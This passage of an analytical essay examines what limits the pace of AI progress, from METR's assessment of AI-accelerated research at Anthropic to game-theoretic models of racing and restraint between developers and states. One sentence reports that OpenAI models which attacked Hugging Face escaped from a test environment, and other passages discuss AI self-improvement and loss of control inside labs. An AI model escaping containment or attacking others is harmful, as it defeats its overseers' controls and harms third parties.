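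METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other causes mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be the most useful part for judging which limit sets the pace.

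Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling research effort, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through larger training runs and better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If AI speeds up only the search for better methods, methods must contribute three units, three times as much as before, to bring the total to four. On other reasonable assumptions the multiple is nearer 2.5, and Cotra uses a range of two to three. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

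Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of research labour:

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in research labour), with experiment compute held fixed

Speeding up progress in methods two- to threefold takes four to nine times the labour. When researchers work faster, they also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, while staff there informally estimate about twelve times.

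If ten times the research labour doubles the pace of AI progress, as those numbers suggest, a 1% increase in labour raises the pace by roughly 0.3%. Research labour was therefore only one of the limits on AI progress, and shortages of other inputs cancel most of the benefit of a large gain in research productivity. The 0.3% figure is more an illustration than a measurement, because it depends on Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally.

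Anthropic's compute for experiments did not necessarily stay fixed. A company whose researchers suddenly have ten times as many ideas to test has good reason to give them more chips, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Multiplying the 80% that METR credits to AI by labour's share reduces it to 44%. Tadepalli concludes that this makes rules restricting research compute look more attractive.

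The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips, which would have to come from suppliers who are short of them or be diverted from training runs and customers. The division of credit between compute and AI also depends partly on how contributions are counted, because without AI to generate ideas, much of the extra compute would have had nothing useful to test. Still, if AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, limiting those chips limits how fast AI can improve itself.

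### What a speed-up reveals about the binding constraint

Anthropic's researchers became much more productive and its models improved faster, so a shortage of research labour had been limiting progress to some degree. This is probably also the best evidence there is about restraint. If caution had been holding the models back, making researchers faster would have changed very little. Engineering, rather than caution, therefore seems to have limited Anthropic's pace until October 2026.

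That can change without any new rule. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. The company reaches this threshold when it sees or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, for reasons plausibly connected with AI doing the research. Cotra thought in early November that the company had already crossed the threshold. In its filing to sell shares, the company said only that it might do so imminently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A limit defined by the pace of progress can't restrain anyone until people agree on how fast progress is, and agreeing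 may become harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Better disclosure would help outsiders tell whether a company's pace is limited by choice or by a shortage of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each developer report how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures bear most directly on the question. Outsiders could see a choice if a company left chips idle or moved them out of research while it still had promising experiments to run, and a shortage if every chip was busy and researchers were queuing for more. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate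 on a slower pace, so tracking them over time could show whether an agreement was having any effect.

None of this evidence shows how far restraint could slow AI. Even if engineering and economics set the pace now, restraint might still be able to slow it a great deal.

### Institutions that slow AI without meaning to

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, see different limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed, and adoption is slow. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years later, after firms had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals, courts and banks will also adopt AI slowly, because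 mistakes there can do serious harm and somebody has to answer for them.

Institutions can slow AI's effects on the world without coordinating. A hospital that wants evidence before it trusts a diagnostic program is protecting its own patients, and a bank that insists on human approval is avoiding lawsuits. Together, such precautions may slow those effects more than any treaty would. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more weight on making society resilient than on restricting who can build AI.

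Most of this slows the use of AI without directly slowing its development. Slow adoption could still hold development back by depriving AI companies of revenue for the next training run and of lessons from real use. The revenue figures suggest that companies had not run short of money by early 2026. They still might if they borrow heavily against expected sales and institutions adopt AI too slowly for those sales to happen.

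AI research also largely avoids the institutional delays that slow adoption elsewhere. A company that builds a model can start using it to develop the next one the same day, without approval from a regulator, a hospital board or a customer. Its staff know the technology well and can test much of the model's output on a computer. If METR is right about Anthropic, the people building AI are also the fastest to adopt it. The distinction that makes Narayanan and Kapoor persuasive about the wider economy therefore gives little reassurance about loss of control, which could start inside a laboratory.

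Local opposition to data centres also slows AI development directly, though few of the opponents are trying to delay superintelligence. Residents object to noise, water use, new power lines and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes in the United States, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed by March 2025. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

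Those sums exaggerate the effect on the pace of AI development. They count the announced value of projects, including many that would have served ordinary cloud computing, and a company refused in one county can often build in another. The effect also depends on which input is scarcest. Losing a site causes no immediate delay if developers are still waiting for chips, but it slows training if they have chips in warehouses and no electricity to run them. Such opposition can matter without any agreement among laboratories, but it would not be aimed at the most dangerous work. A town council can't tell a data centre that runs experiments on self-improving AI from one that stores photographs, so it may well block the less dangerous one.

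### From technical limits to the urgency of restraint

Ege Erdil, one of the three founders who wrote that AI's future is already written, now works at Google DeepMind. In November 2026 he discussed AI's prospects with Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. They disagreed mainly about how far AI systems could improve themselves without more chips or data. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected today's weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear quickly after that. He put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 above 50%. Erdil put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

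Their dispute, like the argument about Anthropic, depends on how well research labour can replace experiment compute. The better it can, the likelier it is that progress will feed on itself. METR had put a related question to forecasters a year earlier in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Both AI experts and people with strong records of prediction doubted that the growth of physical compute would accelerate much, and thought gains from improving models after their main training were the likeliest to speed up. Even when asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median chance of only 20.5% to a threefold acceleration, and the other forecasters gave 18%.

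Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and his view of the technical limits helps explain why. Suppose, hypothetically, that pausing now would prevent a disaster four times as costly as the pause. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster without it is above 25%, so someone who puts that chance at 50% should want to pause at once, while someone who puts it at 20% should wait. But suppose that preparations costing a tenth as much as a pause would make an effective pause possible later, if the danger proved real. That later pause would have a net benefit of three times its cost, so the preparations are worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above about 3.3%, and both people should want them.

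The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected. Neither thought the gap between 20% and 50% was very large, given the stakes, and both thought that society needed a serious plan and did not have one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well is likely to require a global treaty. Erdil can consistently believe that full automation is coming and that governments should prepare to influence how it happens. His doubts about self-improvement imply that governments have more time to prepare, but a 20% chance of running out of time before 2029 is too high to justify delay.

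## The view that competition forces developers to go fast

The leaders of an AI company may be able to slow down, and may want to, but believe that slowing alone would be a mistake. If they slow and their rivals don't, they lose customers, staff and influence over how AI turns out, and the dangerous systems arrive almost as soon anyway. This view is consistent with the evidence that chips and research skill limit the pace today. In the earlier formula, competition increases the pace that restraint allows until the engineering figure is the lower of the two. It also increases the engineering figure, because developers raise money for chips partly to keep ahead of one another.

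### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a general version of this argument in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than people shape it. He wanted to reconcile the work of historians who study a single invention closely, and find people arguing, changing their minds and trying approaches that fail, with the work of scholars who look across centuries and find steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks each group is right at its own scale, and that competition connects their findings.

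A group can refuse a technology for a while. But if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must eventually copy it or lose resources to those who did. Over long periods, powerful technologies therefore spread even if most people would have preferred to live without them. Other scholars had said that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe, who by then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, replied in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

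Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did largely without firearms for about two centuries. In 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could from Western industry.

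Competition ended Japan's choice, but only after two centuries, when a strong enough rival arrived. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. The theory therefore allows for long delays where rivals are weak or far away. Leading AI developers are only months apart and sell to the same customers, so any one of them can probably delay only briefly.

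Selection also works differently when a technology can destroy everyone. In ordinary competition, a group that adopts something ruinous declines, and the others learn from its mistake. If one developer's mistake kills people everywhere, no careful group is left to benefit, so competition would reward recklessness until the disaster.

States and companies imagine the results of competition and act before those results arrive, much as aircraft designers, in Dafoe's example, test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. This foresight could save states and companies from a catastrophe, but it also makes them respond to threats that nobody has yet made. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence may begin its own project first.

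Dafoe still thinks people can make a difference. He calls global coordination almost a necessary and sufficient condition for AI to go well, since a coordinated world could limit even imperfectly controlled AI to safe uses. He thinks campaigns do better to look for places where effort has lasting effects than to fight structural pressures that counteract their efforts.

### A model of a race between AI teams

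Dafoe's argument covers centuries and gives little indication of how much safety a particular developer would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of that choice.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called *μ*. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

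score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A large *μ* means that skill mostly decides the race, and a small one means that a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

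Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose too that all *n* teams have chosen the same level of safety, and that one of them considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it. The drawback is that it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI has become more dangerous by ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

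*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Below 1, the equilibrium carries a risk of disaster, and no team gains by being more careful alone. All the teams have cut safety by the same amount, so none is more likely to win than before.

Under the formula, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and their enmity. With *μ* = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. The risk is 33% with three teams and 60% with five, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by cutting corners. If the five teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to 20%.

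### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about one another and found that this increased the danger. The figures below apply their formulas to two teams with *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

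A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. Disaster becomes likely when every team is weak, because one of them still wins. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The best team always wins in that case, but it has to leave the second team no reason to gamble on overtaking it. The highest level of safety at which it can do this is

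safety of the leading team = its lead in capability / *e*

up to the maximum of 1. A team that leads by 0.3 at full enmity can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At half the enmity, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. This is an exact version of burning a lead, and it implies that a leader can buy more caution with a given lead if it would find a rival's success tolerable.

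Some of these results have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, making everyone's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team then rarely beats all the others.

The finding seems to weaken the case for AI companies disclosing more about their progress, since two developers who discover that they are almost level may both cut corners. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to race better. An agreement to slow down would need information about what developers are doing, which is different from how close they are to winning. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a company had kept to a limit without publishing its test scores. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage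 the trust that an agreement needs. They favour merging teams, building trust between them, and directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

A larger limitation is that in the model some team always finishes the race. No team can stop, wait a year or propose that they all do so, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The model can therefore show how competition reduces safety once every team is committed to building, but not whether they would commit if each knew that the others would hold back.

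### How people behave in a simulated race

Real people may not reason like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

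The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the groups facing 60% and 90%. A player's general appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns and found that players tended to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had. For a player who was level and had just played safe, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80% in the fullest version of the analysis.

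Players who were behind also took more risks, which gave the paper its title. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found both patterns in an exploratory search after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. Unsafe players also endangered only their own winnings, so they lacked the extra reason for caution that a developer has if it fears a worldwide catastrophe.

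### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, traces the thought experiment to work done at RAND in the 1950s. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon applies it to AI in its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that is at least as good as people at all kinds of mental work.

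*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Each country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although they would each have got 3 if neither had raced.

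*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, gives a much more pessimistic version of this view. It lists five conditions that together make a coordination failure very hard to escape: there are many independent actors, their choices harm others, each gains by defecting whatever the rest do, all would be better off if everyone cooperated, and nobody can easily enforce an agreement. Dasdan thinks AI meets all five, and offers the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence, since both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But those countries were already fighting each other, and a drone doesn't threaten to kill the side that launches it. The example therefore doesn't show that AI developers would gain by racing even if the others held back, as the third condition requires.

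Carlsmith challenges that condition with an example involving two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If your rival does, the chance is 60%, because you trust your own precautions more. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%. To work out what you should do, we can assign invented values to the outcomes: 1 for a world led by your country, 0.4 for a world led by your rival, 0.7 for a shared order and 0 for extinction. We also assume that each country is equally likely to win if both rush.

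Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the world that survives gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 if you rush alone and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if only your rival rushes. If both rush, you get the average of those two figures, 0.33, and if neither rushes, you get 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| **You rush** | 0.50 | 0.33 |

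You do better by matching your rival, since rushing beats holding back by 0.33 to 0.16 if your rival rushes, and holding back beats rushing by 0.63 to 0.50 if your rival holds back. If the same is true for your rival, this is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which both countries rush and one in which neither does. Both prefer the second, and neither needs a penalty to stay there, because rushing alone would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction for a prize that isn't worth it.

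*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and its rivals. It calls the situation a trust dilemma and argues that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes the race extremely dangerous, because a rival that believed it was about to lose everything might go to war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, includes risks that build up over time in a model of the race and finds that they could likewise create conditions for cooperation.

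### What would turn it back into a prisoner's dilemma

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If a country values the shared order at less than about 0.56, 90% of that value is below the 0.50 it could get by rushing alone, so it does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint to a race if they value the shared order at more than about 0.37, so between 0.37 and 0.56 they face a true prisoner's dilemma. An American leader who thinks sharing power with China would be only slightly better than living under Chinese domination is in that position, even if the leader takes the danger of extinction seriously.

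How much the extra time improves safety matters just as much. If the shared order stays at 0.7 but going slowly leaves the risk of extinction above about 29% instead of cutting it to 10%, rushing alone becomes the better choice again. So whether researchers could use a delay well, the technical question that divided Amodei and Lifland, also affects whether rivals have any reason to respect one.

A lower estimate of the danger has the same effect. If you think Carlsmith's risks are all two and a half times too high, and should be 20%, 24% and 4%, then rushing alone is worth 0.80 to you and mutual restraint only 0.67. You would still prefer mutual restraint to both countries rushing, which is worth 0.55, but you would do better by rushing if your rival holds back. People who fear AI moderately may therefore need an enforceable agreement more than people who fear it intensely.

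The incentives can also favor restraint more than in a stag hunt. The calculation so far assumes that only the winner's AI can cause extinction, but Carlsmith points out that your own rushing might add to the danger from your rival's. Suppose both countries finish their systems and either system could kill everybody, with the two risks independent. Humanity then has a 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, chance of surviving a race, and the race is worth 0.14 to you. That is slightly less than the 0.16 you would get by letting your rival rush alone, so you should hold back even then. The margin is small enough that a country that valued its rival's victory at less than 0.4 might reasonably rush.

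Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that winning the race to AGI is worth less than the dilemma assumes. A country that built AGI first might not be able to dominate the others, because they could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Very rapid self-improvement might also leave no human in control of the winning system. They therefore lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1. This weakens the case for racing but doesn't defeat it, because a country would still do better by racing if its rival raced, and no worse if its rival held back. Their conclusion also requires an argument that a country's refusal to race makes its rival less likely to race.

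### How expecting a race can start one

In a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, the best choice depends on what you expect your rival to do. With the values used above, holding back is the better choice only if you think your rival is more than about 57% likely to do the same. A country that puts that chance at 50% should therefore rush, even though it would much prefer that both held back. Its rival then sees the new data centres, lowers its own estimate and rushes too, which makes each country's distrust appear justified.

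Lower stakes make this less likely. If you value a world led by your own country at 0.8 and one led by your rival at 0.6, holding back is the better choice as long as your rival is more than about 26% likely to do the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, reducing enmity always reduced the risk. Anything that makes a rival's success less frightening, such as a believable promise to share the benefits of AI, may encourage restraint more than a small improvement in safety would.

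Carlsmith objects to taking it for granted that a rival will defect. If mutual restraint is possible, each side makes it more likely by credibly showing that it is willing to do its part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race could become self-fulfilling. In July 2025 they thought that no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download. In October 2026, writing with Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they worried that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

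These judgments concern governments that want to dominate one another. Companies race for customers and investors even without that ambition. It is also hard to tell how much competition forces them to go fast and how much they use it as an excuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching AGI before authoritarian ones. OpenAI has used the contest with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material that would have cost it money whether or not China was competing. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. That is what one would expect if competition punishes restraint, but a company that simply wanted to grow might have done the same.

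The formula for the leading team's safety may help distinguish developers that hurry because of competition from those that hurry for other reasons. If a developer cuts corners only because rivals are close behind, it should become more careful whenever its lead grows. A developer that uses a larger lead to pull further ahead probably has other reasons for hurrying. The short pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer can hold back on its own for at least a few weeks, so the inability to slow down is a matter of degree.

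*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) examine when self-interest alone would lead rivals to hold back.

### Developers who do not believe in the danger

Both games assume that the players fear the same disaster, but Carlsmith admits that a real participant may not. Suppose your rival thinks there is no risk of extinction. With the same values as before, it gets 1 if it rushes alone, 0.7 if neither country rushes, 0.7 if both do and 0.4 if only you rush. It therefore rushes whatever it expects you to do, so this isn't a stag hunt. It also gains nothing from an agreement that both should slow down, because it gets 0.7 either way. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma either, because in that game both sides would want such an agreement.

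A race can start even if only one side dismisses the danger. If you accept Carlsmith's risk estimates and your rival doesn't, you know that it will rush, and your best response is to rush too, for a payoff of 0.33 rather than 0.16. An outside observer would see two countries racing and might conclude that neither took the danger seriously.

With more developers, it becomes more likely that at least one doubts the danger. The careful ones can't solve this by trusting one another more. They have to change the doubter's mind or its incentives. Stronger evidence of danger might change its mind, and within one country a law can change its incentives without convincing anybody. Between countries, a government that thought the fear was nonsense might still slow down in exchange for something it wanted, such as a trade deal, or because it couldn't get the chips.

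## The view that rivals can slow down without an agreement

Rivals might slow down without trusting one another or signing an agreement. A company might hold back because a disaster would ruin it along with its competitors. A government might do so because another government threatens to wreck its data centres, or because it can't buy enough chips. If such pressures work, slowing AI development takes less collective wisdom than Grace and Carlsmith suppose.

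### Two firms that share a disaster

In September 2026, the month Amodei called for a slower pace, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper on when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

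Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profit at the rate

profit = exp(*aA* − *bB*)

where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's, and exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Both *a* and *b* are positive, and *a* is larger. A firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, and both gain if they advance together.

As an invented example, let *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years. If both firms race from a tie, each gains one unit of capability a year, and their profits grow at a rate of *a* − *b*, or 0.2. If both keep level with the safety threshold, their profits grow at only 0.1, but they face no danger. Suppose that the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, is the same anywhere above the threshold. A hazard of 0.10 a year, which is roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster within the year, exactly cancels the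 extra growth from racing. In general, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

Two firms can both prefer pacing and still fail to achieve it, as the prisoner's dilemma shows, so this comparison alone does not show that pacing is an equilibrium. But here each firm can see the other's progress and respond. If one starts racing, the other does too, and both end up in the joint race they like less than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing therefore also becomes an equilibrium at 0.10.

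Racing remains an equilibrium well above that point. If its rival will race regardless, a firm can reduce the danger only while it is ahead, and each unit of capability it gives up lowers its future profits in proportion to *a*. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*, or 0.25.

| Yearly hazard in the example | Equilibrium behavior |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing only |
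| 0.10 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in a stag hunt. The difference in profit between racing and slowing down can be tiny. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, which uses different numbers, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. If the firm slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns about 1.5% less than if it races throughout. It therefore races, though a fairly small penalty for racing might lead it to slow down.

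Tied firms also stop and let safety catch up if capabilities start slightly above the safety threshold, but they keep racing if capabilities start far above it, because a long pause would give up years of growth while the danger continued. With the numbers above, a hazard of 0.15 and future profits discounted at 30% a year, the firms pause if safety can catch up within about a year and race if it would take longer. If Lifland is right that safety researchers need many years, firms that would have paced if capabilities had started level with safety might race because capabilities are already too far ahead.

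The rapid growth of the AI market also makes pacing harder. If rising capability produced all of the 4.7-fold revenue growth that Todd reports for 2025, and that growth continued, *a* − *b* would be about 1.5. With *g* at 0.5, firms would then pace only if they expected more than a 50% chance of disaster every year. Revenue isn't profit and such growth can't last, so this is not a forecast. But it suggests that the fear of losing future profits does little to slow an industry growing this fast. Executives who also want to avoid dying or killing others have a stronger reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh leave out such motives, and acknowledge that including them would make pacing easier.

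### Hidden progress and faster safety research

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, during which a new model earns nothing, creates no risk and stays invisible to the rival. A firm can therefore race in secret for the *L* years of the delay and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. A rival that then starts racing at the same speed never closes the gap, so the firm that raced first earns extra profit until a disaster happens.

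In the same example, firms can keep pacing at a hazard of 0.15 if progress stays hidden for no more than about 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11, the limit is about four months. Firms that only just prefer pacing need to see each other's progress almost immediately, while above a hazard of 0.25 they can keep pacing however long the delay.

This gives companies a selfish reason to admit outside evaluators such as METR, because a company that reveals its progress makes it safer for its rival to go slowly. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about sharing information doesn't apply here, because the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once and can't respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's treatment of risk is less convincing, because they assume that hidden models are harmless until release. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment.

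Faster safety research makes pacing easier in the model, because firms that keep level with the threshold give up less growth. If the hazard is constant and *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.02, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at hazards above 0.05.

The result is less encouraging if the hazard starts at zero and increases steadily with the leader's distance above the threshold. Faster safety research then also makes racing less dangerous, because the leader never gets far ahead of safety. In the example with *g* at 0.5, racing remains an equilibrium unless each unit of distance adds more than about 0.25 to the yearly hazard. As *g* approaches 1, that figure falls to 0.05 but no lower. Firms can therefore still end up in a race when safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development, although the race is much less dangerous.

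### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a catastrophe that hurts everyone equally gives nobody a reason to stop. Suppose that winning a race is worth 1 and losing it is worth nothing, and that whoever wins, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe worth −10 to both sides. The winner expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, and the loser −2, so winning is better by 0.8. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the winner expects −19.2 and the loser −20, so winning is still better by 0.8. Both sides would prefer that nobody finished the race, but a country that is sure its rival will finish should try to finish first, however terrible the catastrophe.

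Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals deploy AI even though they expect it to leave them worse off, and finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. Tan thinks a smaller AI disaster would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

Although a disaster hurts both sides equally in both models, Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan, mainly because their firms can respond to each other. One firm's restraint can therefore lead to the other's and lower the total danger. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will keep accelerating, so slowing down affects who wins but does little to prevent a disaster. These assumptions make Tan's result compatible with the RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study countries that have yet to commit themselves and find that mutual restraint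 can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

American AI companies seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. They release products often enough that they can follow one another's progress, and the heads of several have publicly supported a slower pace. Two governments that each expect superintelligence to decide who rules the world are closer to Tan's players. Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the harm, or sharing the winner's gains with the loser. Both remedies could work, but somebody would have to enforce them. Countries would probably need an agreement to do that, whereas the view holds that self-interest is enough without one.

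### When a government would rather pause

Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, which they posted in May 2026. Two countries each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. The result depends on four quantities:

- how far one country is ahead of the other
- how much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 (no better) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
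- how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence, compared with the benefit of winning safely
- how uncertain the race is

Roussel and colleagues assume that the winner's AI is safe if the winner paused, but that there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if it raced. They base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. They acknowledge that median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5%, so the 15% is a judgement and could easily be several times too high or too low.

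The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause, and in "Preemption" both race. "Trust" is a stag hunt, in which the countries can settle into either both pausing or both racing. In "Subversion" the leading country pauses while the other races to overtake it.

Suppose the countries are level and the winner takes everything. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. At the lower of the two uncertainty levels that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas make racing the only equilibrium if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the countries are in Trust, and above 8.9 both pause whatever they expect of each other. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0, so it races. One that considers extinction ten times as bad as victory is good would pause even if its rival raced.

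Lower stakes make pausing easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two cutoffs drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner still takes everything but the uncertainty doubles, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formulas one country always wins, so the variable measures how much luck decides the race. When luck matters more, a small gain in speed makes less difference to who wins, so cutting corners is less tempting.

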